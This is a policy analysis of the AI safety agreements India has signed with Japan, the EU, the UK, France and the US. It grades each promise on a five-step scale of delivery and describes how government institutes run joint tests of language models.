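# AI safety cooperation between India and foreign partners: what was announced and what was delivered

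## India's AI agreements and how their delivery can be traced

India has signed many agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) with foreign governments and institutes since 2023. Some are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written agreements to cooperate that are usually non-binding and often have no budget. Others are joint statements, which governments usually issue after their leaders or ministers meet. In several of these texts, the partners promise to work on safe or trustworthy AI. AI safety is the effort to find and reduce the harm that AI systems could cause. Much of it consists of model evaluation, or structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how it fails.

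If India and a partner country announced that their institutes would evaluate AI models together, and then did so, a reader would expect to find some evidence a year later, such as the name of the office in charge, a call for research proposals, a workshop with a date and a programme, a test report, or a paper with authors from both countries. If the reader finds nothing, the plan may have been dropped, but the work may also be confidential or have barely started.

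### The Indian bodies behind the agreements

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads national AI policy. It signs digital agreements with foreign ministries in its own name and answers questions about them in Parliament.

The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Cabinet approved in March 2024, sits under MeitY. A division of Digital India Corporation, a company that MeitY set up, runs the Mission, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to Parliament. Its five-year budget is ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report, gives the official split.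 Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need, gets ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total. "Safe & Trusted AI" gets ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2%. Other ministries could pay for safety work with foreign partners, but a partnership that relied on this line alone would share roughly 2.5 million dollars with every domestic safety project over five years.

The Mission also signs agreements itself, including a February 2026 statement of intent with Business Sweden, the Swedish trade promotion body, according to Lokmat Times' *India, Sweden sign AI pact; launch SITAC to boost tech, trade ties* (2026). It is also the parent of the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a central office with partner institutions that the government announced in January 2025, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

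Lawyers at the Ministry of External Affairs check the texts of agreements and maintain a public database, which is the first place to look for the wording of a promise. The ministry's *Legal and Treaties Division* describes the database as an attempt to link to India's treaties, agreements and MoUs with foreign countries since 1950. A list kept by the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) includes a 2017 External Affairs memo on procedures for foreign MoUs. The memo's file number comes from a "Monitoring Cell", which suggests that the ministry also does some follow-up.

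The Department of Science and Technology (DST) matters because many public laboratories cannot set their own terms with foreign partners. CSIR runs a national network of these laboratories, and its procedures (CSIR, 2023) require an agreement with a foreign research organisation to conform to DST's bilateral agreement with that country, if there is one. Otherwise, the proposal goes to the Ministry of External Affairs and the industry department for clearance. Joint research can therefore fall under a general science agreement. For example, India and the United Kingdom signed an MoU on research and innovation in April 2023, and News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service, reported that they reviewed its progress in early 2026. The Science and Innovation Council oversees the two countries' scientific cooperation as a whole. Someone who searched only MeitY's announcements for joint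 safety research could miss a project under such an agreement.

CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is the government's cybersecurity agency. It issues alerts on AI-driven attacks, and in May 2023 it published advice on defending against threats from AI-based applications, according to the Centre for Responsible AI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*. CERT-In has its own MoU with the United States, which the two countries have renewed, according to the legal news service SCC Online.

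### What each kind of agreement commits a government to

A joint statement records what governments agree on and intend to do, but nobody can enforce it. The same is true of the declaration issued at the end of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. PRS Legislative Research (2026), which tracks the Indian Parliament, describes the declaration's initiatives as voluntary and non-binding. An MoU usually specifies more precisely who will cooperate and on what, but it can also leave out funding. A funded programme has a budget and normally an end date and an office that spends the money and has to account for it.

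A change in Indian procedure makes it easier to tell an MoU from a budget commitment. On 18 February 2026 the Cabinet Secretariat waived prior Cabinet approval for some international documents that India signs during the prime minister's official visits abroad or visits to India by foreign heads of state or government. According to *Cabinet Approval Relaxed for Certain International Instruments*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, the Ministry of External Affairs' lawyers must vet the text. The document must create no binding financial implications, and its title must not contain the word "treaty", "convention" or "agreement". Every six months the ministry gives the Cabinet a list of what India signed this way. Documents that must go to the Cabinet Committee on Security, whose remit includes defence and internal security, still follow the old procedure.

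So an MoU exempt from Cabinet approval cannot bind India to spend anything. Any money for the work has to come from elsewhere, such as a research funder's call for proposals, and readers can look there for evidence of whether the promise was serious. Rediff's *No Cabinet Nod Needed For Some PM Visit Pacts* (2026) describes these documents as focused on cooperation or intent. Ministries can still act on an intention, but a signature alone is little evidence that they did.

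A budget doesn't show delivery either, because each project may still need its own agreement. In August 2024 India and Ukraine signed a five-year MoU on community development projects, in which India agreed to pay in full for projects of up to 1.5 million US dollars. Three months later the two governments still had to sign a further MoU for each project, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Mission to Achieve Viksit Bharat 2047* (2024), an answer to Parliament.

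### Technical AI safety cooperation and other AI cooperation

Technical AI safety cooperation is shared work that produces evidence or tools related to AI risks. It includes joint research, joint model evaluation, and exchanges of data, tools or technical staff. Testers need compute and access to models, including unreleased frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Chips count as safety cooperation only if someone uses them for safety work, so a shared data centre for training translation software does not qualify.

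Most kinds of AI cooperation fall outside this definition. MeitY's language technology division, BHASHINI, signed an MoU with Kathmandu University to build Nepali speech and text data and translation tools, according to Informatics' *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026). The project is technical, but its purpose is to make AI work in Nepali. The statement of intent with Business Sweden is about developing and using AI and about trade. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that India also has MoUs with 24 countries on digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and public services), according to Prokerala's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026). Those MoUs can involve workshops, expert consultations and pilot projects without anyone studying an AI risk.

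India also does AI safety work without a foreign partner. By December 2024 the IndiaAI Mission had chosen eight "Responsible AI" projects. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur are studying machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's effect from a trained model. Other teams are building tools to audit algorithms or test models for fairness. All eight lead applicants are Indian, so the projects, as the ministry describes them, don't count as international cooperation.

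### A five-step scale for delivery

The delivery scale helps compare promises as different as a workshop and a research fund. It has five steps: announced, responsible body named, money committed, activity held, and output published. Each promise gets the highest step that a public record supports. A promise can reach a later step without an earlier one, as when two institutes hold a workshop without announcing a budget, so it helps to note any missing steps.

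MeitY and the French economy ministry signed an MoU on digital technologies during one of the prime minister's visits to France, in August 2019 or July 2023. In its answer to Parliament, the Ministry of External Affairs describes the MoU's benefit as support for adopting digital technology and best practices, but gives no project, sum or event. In the same answer, the ministry reports that an IIT Delhi campus in Abu Dhabi, the subject of a July 2023 MoU, was open and offering degree courses.

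| Step | What a public record has to show | India–France MoU on digital technologies | IIT Delhi campus in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A text or statement with the promise in it | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible body named | The ministry, office or institute in charge | Yes: MeitY and the French economy ministry | Yes: IIT Delhi |
| Money committed | A budget, grant or funded call | None stated | None stated |
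| Activity held | An event, test, visit or project that took place | None stated | Yes: courses under way |
| Output published | A report, dataset, tool or paper | None stated | None stated |

On this evidence, the French MoU has reached the second step and the campus has reached the fourth. The fifth step suits research better than it suits a university campus. The French MoU's grade is provisional because another record could raise it. But the comparison shows that an institution with a definite task can produce visible results in sixteen months, the time between the Abu Dhabi MoU and the answer to Parliament.

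### Where evidence of delivery can turn up

Funders' calls for proposals and award lists are probably the best evidence in the middle of the scale. A call shows that a funder has committed money and for what purpose, and an award list also names the teams. Ministries' annual reports can show that a meeting or exchange took place, but ministries choose what to include. An event with a date and named participants is stronger evidence than a sentence about "strengthened ties".

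Cooperation on model evaluation can be traced through institutes' membership lists and test reports. Membership of an international network shows only that an institute can take part in the network's discussions. To show that its staff tested anything, a reader needs a report that gives the model, the method and the institutes that took part. Co-authored papers are good evidence of joint research, but Indian and foreign researchers often write papers together without any help from their governments. A joint paper therefore counts as delivery of an agreement only if something links the two, such as a grant number in the acknowledgements. Partner countries also publish their own records, so a programme with few Indian records may be documented in British or Japanese ones.

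Parliamentary answers are useful because an MP can ask a ministry directly what became of an agreement. The Centre for Responsible AI, a research centre at IIT Madras, found about 80 to 100 questions on AI in the winter session of 2024, which lasted less than four weeks. The answers vary in clarity. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), an MP asked whether the planned institute would advise or regulate, and whether the government had settled how to choose its members. By the Centre's account, MeitY answered that it had held a consultation on the institute's framework and scope. MeitY was clearer on AI-related data breaches, putting on record that the national crime records bureau had no information about them.

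In August 2026 the Ministry of External Affairs told Parliament that the prime minister's foreign visits since 2021 had led to 316 agreements, in areas from defence to sport (Mehta, 2026, *Govt Spent ₹557.51 Crore On PM Modi's Foreign Visits To 77 Countries*). The 35-page reply included a country-by-country annexure (Telangana Today, 2026). A list like this is a good guide to what to look up, but the total doesn't show how many of the agreements led to action.

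Digital infrastructure provides a small example of how much agreements and delivery can differ. KNN India's *India Signs MoUs With 23 Countries To Promote India Stack* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government named 23 countries with MoUs on India's digital platforms and eight where its instant payment system, UPI, was in operation. Only Sri Lanka appears on both lists. The other seven countries may well have payment agreements of another type, as the United Arab Emirates does, but the MoU list would still have been a poor guide to where UPI worked.

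### What two ministries told Parliament

The Ministry of External Affairs' answer of 29 November 2024 is the more informative of the two. MPs had asked for the current status of MoUs on development projects from the prime minister's visits over five years, and the ministry replied with two tables containing forty numbered rows in total. Some entries describe results that a person could go and see. India and Mauritius had opened a runway and a jetty on the island of Agalega. In Sri Lanka, Indian visitors could pay with UPI. A digital training project in Bangladesh was 80% complete in physical terms and 75% in financial terms.

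Many other entries give much less detail. Twelve of the forty rows have the same status, "Under discussion/at various stages of implementation", which could cover almost any stage before completion. Six of the twelve are agreements with Saudi Arabia from October 2019, so they were five years old by then. Several American entries give only a signing date. None of the forty rows mentions AI, but little can be concluded from that, because the question concerned development projects and the ministry described its table of projects inside India as illustrative.

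The status column can understate how active a partnership is. For an MoU between India's medical research council and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, it gives only the date of signing, 24 September 2024. But the MoU was meant to continue support for an existing joint research centre in Chennai, which the ministry called "highly productive". A reader relying on that column alone would have put this working research partnership at the bottom of the scale.

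On 11 December 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) answered an MP's request for details of international partnerships to develop ethical AI governance frameworks and standards. The answer, *AI Governance and Development* (2024), listed memberships, summits and declarations. India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, and had hosted its summit in December 2023 with more than 22,000 participants. A second gathering in July 2024 drew more than 12,000. India had also signed G20 declarations and the UN's Global Digital Compact, co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI, and joined the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI.

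These things happened, and some of them produced published texts. But the minister named no bilateral partner, joint research project, shared budget or jointly built tool. The answer records the diplomacy fairly fully but contains almost no evidence of technical cooperation. It also does not report the status of any agreement, which the External Affairs ministry tried to do.

By contrast, in the domestic half of the same answer, MeitY listed the eight Responsible AI projects by title and institution, and for two of them it gave the objective and a duration of two years. The ministry could therefore report on individual projects, and it probably had no comparable foreign ones to list in late 2024, before the government had announced its safety institute. But the MP had asked about governance frameworks and standards, so an official could reasonably have left out a technical project. The text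 on international work also looks like standard wording, because MeitY gave the same paragraphs that day to a different MP, who had asked about the IndiaAI Mission's targets and funds.

Fifteen months later the pattern had changed little. When a minister told Parliament in March 2026 about India's work with global partners on responsible AI, he cited the February summit and its declaration as evidence, according to KNN India's *India Working With Global Partners For Inclusive Use Of AI* (2026). MeitY was more specific about other foreign work in its July 2026 answer on digital infrastructure, where it mentioned technical workshops, virtual consultations and detailed feasibility discussions with partners. That answer would reach the fourth step of the scale if the ministry added dates and names.

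### What public records can miss

Some cooperation leaves no public record for good reason. Cybersecurity agencies exchange information about attacks and unfixed weaknesses, and publishing it would help attackers. If CERT-In and its American counterpart have discussed AI-enabled attacks under their MoU, the details may never be published. Agreements that go to the Cabinet Committee on Security may also be harder to trace than an ordinary MoU. A lack of public records in these areas is weak evidence either way, so it doesn't justify grading the work as undelivered or assuming that an extensive secret programme exists.

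Delivery also has to be judged against the time available. The agreements with Saudi Arabia had five years to produce a result that the ministry could report, so their vague status is some evidence that little was delivered. An agreement from the February 2026 summit had been in place for less than ten months by early December. It is fair to expect a named office and perhaps a first workshop in that time, but publishing a joint study would be fast even for partners that already had funding.

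## What the agreements promise

Grading a promise on the delivery scale requires knowing exactly what the governments promised. The scale already covers the named body and the money, but two other details of the wording also help. The verb suggests how firmly the leaders meant the promise, since "decided" is stronger than "encouraged" or "welcomed", and a deadline shows when it is fair to expect a result.

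The joint statement on AI that Prime Ministers Narendra Modi and Sanae Takaichi issued on 2 July 2026 is a good test case because it deals only with AI and touches on all six channels through which India could cooperate on AI safety: joint model evaluation, access to restricted models, joint research, shared data and tools, exchange of people, and compute. None of its clauses specifies a sum of money, so they differ in the verbs they use, the bodies they name and the dates they set.

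### Model evaluation in the India–Japan statement

In the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders "emphasized the need to strengthen cooperation" on the safe design and use of AI. They listed model evaluation, capability assessment (measuring what a model can do), guidelines, tools, and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). This is typical work for a government AI safety institute.

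Emphasising a need is weaker than deciding to meet it, and nowhere in the statement did the leaders use "decided" for model evaluation. They used it for six other things: coordinating in international forums, cybersecurity, becoming "strategic research and development partners", AI infrastructure, resilient and efficient AI, and helping other countries build their AI capacity.

The leaders also didn't say who would do the testing. India and Japan each have a government AI safety institute, but the statement mentions neither. The leaders came closest to an instruction when they "encouraged relevant institutions to explore cooperation" through the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for shared tools and benchmarks that came out of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Before anyone tested a model, an institute would have to decide that this sentence applied to it, explore the idea and reach an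 agreement with its counterpart. Because the clause specifies no responsible body or date, it has reached only the first step of the delivery scale.

The text still has some use, because an official at either institute who wants to propose a joint test can now cite it to show that both prime ministers called for this kind of work.

### Access to frontier models with cyber capabilities

In the clause on frontier models, the leaders recognised that the most capable models have advanced cyber capabilities that can help defenders but that attackers can misuse. A developer may therefore restrict such a model to vetted organisations, an arrangement known as trusted access. The leaders "underlined" that arrangements for evaluation, controlled release and trusted access should depend on the level of risk and take account of the legitimate cyber-defence needs of "responsible partners".

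Neither government promised the other access. They named no company, model or access scheme, and they did not say who counts as a responsible partner. The clause reads most naturally as a shared request that whoever controls these models consider both countries' defenders when deciding who may use them. That makes it closer to a negotiating position than to a plan of work. It is still unusually concrete for a statement about AI by two prime ministers, because it addresses who may use a particular type of model.

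The leaders used a stronger verb in the next sentence, where they "decided" to strengthen cooperation on AI-enabled cybersecurity and on the security of AI systems, with particular attention to critical infrastructure. CERT-In would be an obvious candidate on the Indian side, but the leaders named no agency. They also agreed that AI needs safeguards to protect children, but again gave no one a task.

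They were more definite about diplomacy. They decided to coordinate in the G20, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the United Nations, and reaffirmed a commitment to promote the 2026 action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. These forums already have members and meetings, so officials can keep this promise by attending and agreeing on common positions. That would also produce published principles, but perhaps no tests of any model.

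### Compute, language models and people

On compute, the leaders decided to strengthen cooperation on secure infrastructure, including data centres, AI chips and semiconductors more broadly, but did not specify a site or an amount of computing power. They also decided to assess jointly the opportunities and vulnerabilities across the "AI technology stack", the layers that run from chips to finished applications. The assessment is to be made "from an economic-security perspective", which suggests questions such as where the chips come from and what happens if the supply stops. It could be valuable without addressing AI safety questions such as how a model behaves.

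The leaders were most specific about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They welcomed three memoranda with named parties:

- IIT Bombay and the BharatGen Technology Foundation, which develops Indian language models, agreed on joint research with Japan's National Institute of Informatics.
- Sarvam, an Indian AI company, agreed to work with the Japanese company Preferred Networks across the full technology stack.
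- The IndiaAI Mission agreed with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to support AI developers from both countries.

The memoranda that the leaders "welcomed" are firmer than most of what they "decided", because particular organisations signed them, although "welcomed" itself commits the leaders to nothing. The verb is useful for comparing two vague clauses, but a named body with a task is usually a better guide to whether work will follow.

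The Japanese ministry's version has an unexplained "[P]" after each of the three memoranda. Diplomats often use square brackets in drafts for text that is still pending, so the marks could mean that nobody had signed yet. The Indian version, PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on the prime minister's official website, is almost identical but doesn't have the marks.

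The official list of outcomes removes most of the doubt about whether the memoranda were signed. PMIndia lists all three as items 9, 13 and 14 of the summit's sixteen outcomes, and carries a post by Modi from the same day saying that leading institutions in India's AI ecosystem had signed. An annexure from India's Ministry of External Affairs also lists the IndiaAI–METI memorandum. The marks are therefore probably left over from a draft that officials finished before the signing.

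The list also briefly describes each memorandum's purpose. The research institutes will work on language models for scientific reasoning through joint research exchanges. The IndiaAI Mission will cooperate with GENIAC, the Japanese ministry's programme for generative AI, by matching companies, holding webinars on AI policies and challenges, and supporting joint projects with access to computing resources. This access is the closest the package comes to committing a resource, although the description gives no quantity. The projects could use the computing resources to test models, but the descriptions don't require it.

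The leaders "reaffirmed" a goal that dates from the two foreign ministers' meeting in January 2026: by 2030, Japan is to invite 500 Indians with advanced AI skills. It is the only promise in the statement with both a number and a deadline. The leaders did not say what the 500 should work on, so a developer of shopping apps would count toward the goal as much as a specialist in model testing.

### How the India–Japan wording developed

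The statement grew out of the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative, which began mainly as industrial policy. Modi and the then Japanese prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, launched the initiative in Tokyo in August 2025. At the launch it covered language models, training, capacity building and support for businesses and start-ups, with the aim of a "trustworthy AI ecosystem", according to The Morung Express' *India and Japan announce AI Cooperation Initiative*. The *Japan-India Joint Vision for the Next Decade*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs from the same summit, lists the initiative under economic security, next to supply chains and batteries. According to The Week (2026), Japan said at the time that it wanted to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese AI systems.

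The *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out in January 2026, covers four areas: jointly created AI solutions, institutions and governance, training, and infrastructure. It lists the Japanese ministry or agency in charge of nearly every project. Japan's communications ministry and a state-backed fund would support data centres in Maharashtra. The foreign ministry and Japan's development agency would help MeitY with AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's data-sharing platform, and would build data platforms for transport in Delhi and forestry in West Bengal.

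The governance projects consist of work in the Global Partnership on AI and on international rules, including the Hiroshima AI Process. They do not include model evaluation. METI's language model project includes cooperation towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem, which could cover some testing, but the outline describes it as developing models and bringing universities and companies together.

This outline is more useful than the July statement for tracing delivery because it assigns work to offices, though mostly Japanese ones. For several projects it names a Japanese body and an Indian state but no Indian department, so an Indian MP would find it harder than a Japanese legislator would to know which minister to ask.

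The first AI Strategic Dialogue followed in Mumbai on 21 April 2026. ThePrint's *First India-Japan AI Strategic Dialogue held; both sides seek avenues of cooperation* (2026), a news agency report based on the Indian foreign ministry's account, names the chairs as Amit A Shukla, who handles cyber diplomacy at the ministry, and Hanada Takahiro, his Japanese counterpart for cybersecurity. Officials and companies discussed industrial uses of AI, the movement of skilled workers, joint research and international governance. They agreed to meet again in Japan but had not set dates.

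Neither the ministry's account of the dialogue nor the January outline mentions model evaluation or access to frontier models, so both subjects seem to have entered the public texts only in July. Officials may have discussed them earlier without saying so. Two cyber specialists chaired the dialogue, which may help explain why the most pointed safety clause in July is about models with cyber capabilities, but no public text confirms a link.

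The safety wording is also easy to miss for anyone who reads only the general communiqué from the same July visit, the *16th Japan-India Annual Summit Joint Statement* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On AI, it covers innovation, digital infrastructure and supply chains. It includes the phrase "appropriately mitigating related risks" but nothing about testing.

### The EU text, where both sides named offices

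The European Union and India went further on one point in the strategic agenda to 2030 that they adopted at their New Delhi summit in January 2026. Clause 2.1.7 of the agenda, which is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026), calls for the European AI Office to collaborate more closely with the IndiaAI Mission and the IndiaAI Safety Institute "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

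The clause is short, but unlike the India–Japan statement, it names an office in each party's administration that could be asked a year later what it had done, so it reaches the second step of the delivery scale. It also deals specifically with testing, whereas many other texts mention only a general hope for trustworthy AI.

The testing clause is one line in an agenda that also covers ship recycling and film festivals. A footnote on the agenda's first page rules out any financial commitment or legally binding obligation. The clause has no deadline before 2030, and it doesn't specify which models the offices would test or whether the work would go beyond exchanging methods. None of the thirteen summit outcomes listed by the Indian government (PMIndia, 2026) is specific to AI.

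Other clauses of the agenda cover more of the six channels. The two sides agreed to cooperate on large language models and on training data, including multilingual datasets. They planned to expand an existing arrangement on high-performance computing, with reciprocal access to facilities, researcher exchanges, joint doctoral programmes and co-funding. That arrangement also includes "common benchmarking standards", which in a clause on supercomputers most likely refers to measuring how fast the machines run rather than to evaluating AI models.

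The leaders also asked the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, a meeting of ministers that the two sides set up in 2022, to check progress on the technology part of the agenda. It met in Brussels on 15 July 2026, with India's foreign and commerce ministers among the chairs, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). On AI, the ministers agreed to continue exchanging best practices on adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026). Learning how to get hospitals or small firms to use AI is different from testing models.

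The firmest date from that meeting concerns research. The two sides agreed to start formal negotiations on India's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and to aim to conclude them before the end of 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India deepen technological partnership* (2026). Association would let Indian researchers take part on an equal footing with Europeans. Horizon Europe could then eventually fund joint AI safety research, but it covers fields from farming to nuclear energy, and researchers would have to propose safety projects and win the funding.

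### Britain, France and the United States

The UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), from 9 October, covers AI much more briefly. In it, the British and Indian prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Modi, "expressed happiness at the establishment of" an India–UK Joint Centre for AI. Its purpose is "responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. The statement does not name the centre's host institutions or give its opening date or cost.

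The item just above it in the same list, the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre, does have a stated budget of at least £24 million in joint funding for its first phase. The centre will work on 6G networks, satellite links and telecoms cybersecurity. Some of the money will go on AI, because one of the centre's aims is a mobile network with AI built in. But it is a telecoms budget, and counting it as AI safety funding would be a mistake.

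A centre for trustworthy AI in health could well do technical safety work, such as checking whether a diagnostic model fails more often for some groups of patients, but that depends on its projects, which the statement does not specify. The leaders did not mention model evaluation or the two countries' AI safety bodies. The omission is notable because the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models.

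France and India produced a longer text with less about testing. Modi and President Emmanuel Macron signed a declaration on AI in February 2025, during Modi's visit to France, when the two co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to The Tribune's *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"*, a news agency's account of the declaration, they committed to AI that does not lead to discrimination or spread disinformation. They also wanted companies to develop AI safely, with attention to training data, authorised uses and "control procedures". As reported, the declaration sets out these aims but gives no office the task of checking whether they are met.

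Most of the planned joint work does not concern safety. The two countries intend to encourage industrial partnerships in electronic components and computing capacity, and research partnerships on open language models that support their own languages. The items closest to safety are academic research on the social consequences of AI and stronger cooperation on protecting children online. The leaders also recalled a 2023 MoU on digital technologies, which suggests that MeitY's MoU with the French economy ministry dates from July 2023.

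The declaration's wording was general even though India had shown interest in AI safety cooperation. At a policy roundtable in Paris on 10 February 2025, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, included collaboration on AI safety among India's priorities in global AI policy (Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, 2025). The declaration the two leaders later signed referred more broadly to trustworthy AI. Declarations often lose detail in this way because each side can remove anything it hasn't prepared for.

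However, French and Indian officials had named bodies for research. The list of outcomes from the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) includes a letter of intent between the Department of Science and Technology (DST) and INRIA, France's national institute for computer science, to set up a joint centre for digital sciences. By the time Macron visited India a year later, the two sides had signed a further declaration of intent for the centre, according to PMIndia (2026). A joint call for projects in AI and applied mathematics by DST and the French research funder ANR was still unfinished in February 2026. The leaders urged its "early finalization" but gave no sum or date for it.

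India and the United States focused on infrastructure. In their February 2025 statement, President Donald Trump and Modi promised a roadmap by the end of that year for building large-scale American-origin AI infrastructure in India. They also mentioned the protections and controls that such technology needs. Those are security measures to keep chips and software from unauthorized users, and they would not show whether a model built on the chips behaves as intended.

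### The promises side by side

The table compares four partners. It includes the July 2026 memoranda for Japan and the later texts from 2026 for France and the EU.

| Channel | Japan | European Union | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model evaluation | Mentioned, with no body or date | **Bodies:** European AI Office, IndiaAI Mission, IndiaAI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | None reported |
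| Access to restricted models | Principles for trusted access, with no body or date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None reported |
| Joint research | **Bodies:** IIT Bombay, BharatGen, National Institute of Informatics | **Date:** Horizon Europe talks to conclude before the end of 2026 | **Body:** Joint Centre for AI | **Bodies:** DST with INRIA and with ANR |
| Shared data and tools | Trusted AI Commons, for "relevant institutions" | Language and training datasets, with no body | Not mentioned | Common data resources and open-source tools, with no body |
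| Exchange of people | **Date:** 500 professionals by 2030 | Researcher exchanges and joint doctorates, with no number | Nothing specific to AI | Exchanges among researchers, entrepreneurs and officials, with no number |
| Compute | **Bodies:** IndiaAI Mission and METI | Reciprocal access to supercomputers, with no amount | Not mentioned | Industrial partnerships, with no body |

No cell in the table contains a sum of money. The only large figure close to AI is the £24 million in the British text, which is for telecoms. Ministries can still fund the work later, but none of these promises had reached the third step of the scale when the leaders made them.

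Joint research is the only channel for which all four partners' texts name a body or set a date. Only the EU text does so for model evaluation, and only Japan's text covers restricted models. The partners found it easier to agree on building and studying AI together than on testing it.

Leaders' texts tend to leave details to later papers, such as the Japanese outline of January 2026, which partly explains why Modi and Takaichi's statement doesn't name the testers. But the same statement gives the full names of three research bodies, two companies and a ministry, all of which had memoranda ready for the summit. The safety institutes probably had nothing comparable ready, since the statement could easily have named them too. They could also have had an informal arrangement that neither government wanted to announce.

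Two of the four texts, both from 2026, have explicit language on evaluating models, and the Japanese one also covers the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The French and British texts, both from 2025, have nothing as specific. With so few texts, this difference could easily be chance, and it might not hold if agreements with other partners, such as Australia and Singapore, were included. But one plausible explanation is that governments became more interested in testing as models became more capable.

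The explicit clause in the EU agenda is clear about which offices are involved but barely describes the work, while the one in the Japanese statement describes the work in some detail, including capability assessments and benchmarks, but doesn't say who should do it. To turn either clause into a joint test, officials would still have to choose a model, get its developer's permission if it isn't openly available, find the computing power and agree on who may publish the results.

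## Joint testing of AI models

In 2026 India and the EU agreed that their AI offices should work together on testing, and the prime ministers of India and Japan stressed the need for something similar. Other governments have already tested models together and published their findings, so it is fairly clear what such work would involve. In the most useful example, nine AI safety institutes and similar government offices tested two language models in ten languages in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise step by step.

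### What two institutes need for a joint test

Testers need a model that they are free to run. In February 2025 the institutes used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, so they didn't have to negotiate for access. Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders normally reach them through the developer's online service, where they see only inputs and outputs and the developer can end their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety tests require a look inside the model. To test an unreleased model, at least one of the institutes also needs an agreement with its developer.

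Joint tests have to run on machines that both sides trust. Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. The Japanese and Australian institutes each ran their own tests in one language to see whether a slightly different computing setup changed the answers. Security matters less for models that anyone can download, but if the model is unreleased or the questions concern weapons or hacking, both institutes need systems that outsiders can't get into. Leaked questions can also end up in a model's training data, which makes later results unreliable.

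The partners need a shared method because small differences can make two sets of results impossible to compare. Singapore's staff fixed settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, and wrote a guide for the people marking them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has summarised what ten governments agree on more generally in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The governments agree that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are.

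People do much of the work in joint testing. For the 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. A separate language model evaluated the answers. Human annotators then marked the same answers as acceptable or unacceptable and noted their reasons when they disagreed with its evaluation.

Finally, the partners have to agree on what to publish, preferably before they have any results. In 2025 they named the two models but reported scores only for "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell which model's safeguards were weaker. They did publish the test questions, but more dangerous subjects call for more caution. Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's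 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The international evaluation network

The institutes in the 2025 exercise belong to a network that governments first proposed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to share testing resources and findings, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). India joined the summit's broader ministerial statement but did not sign the statement of intent.

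The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

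India was still not listed as a member in July 2026, when UK AISI described the network's latest meeting, also in Seoul. The network had nevertheless planned to meet in New Delhi that February, during the summit India hosted. Neither the British accounts nor the American one, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), gives a reason for India's absence. India may not have applied, the members may not have invited it, or it may have preferred to stay outside.

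India's not having signed in Seoul doesn't fully explain its absence from the network, because Kenya hadn't signed either and still became a member. Timing probably explains why India wasn't a founding member, since the government announced a safety institute only two months after the network started. It doesn't explain why India remained outside for the next year and a half.

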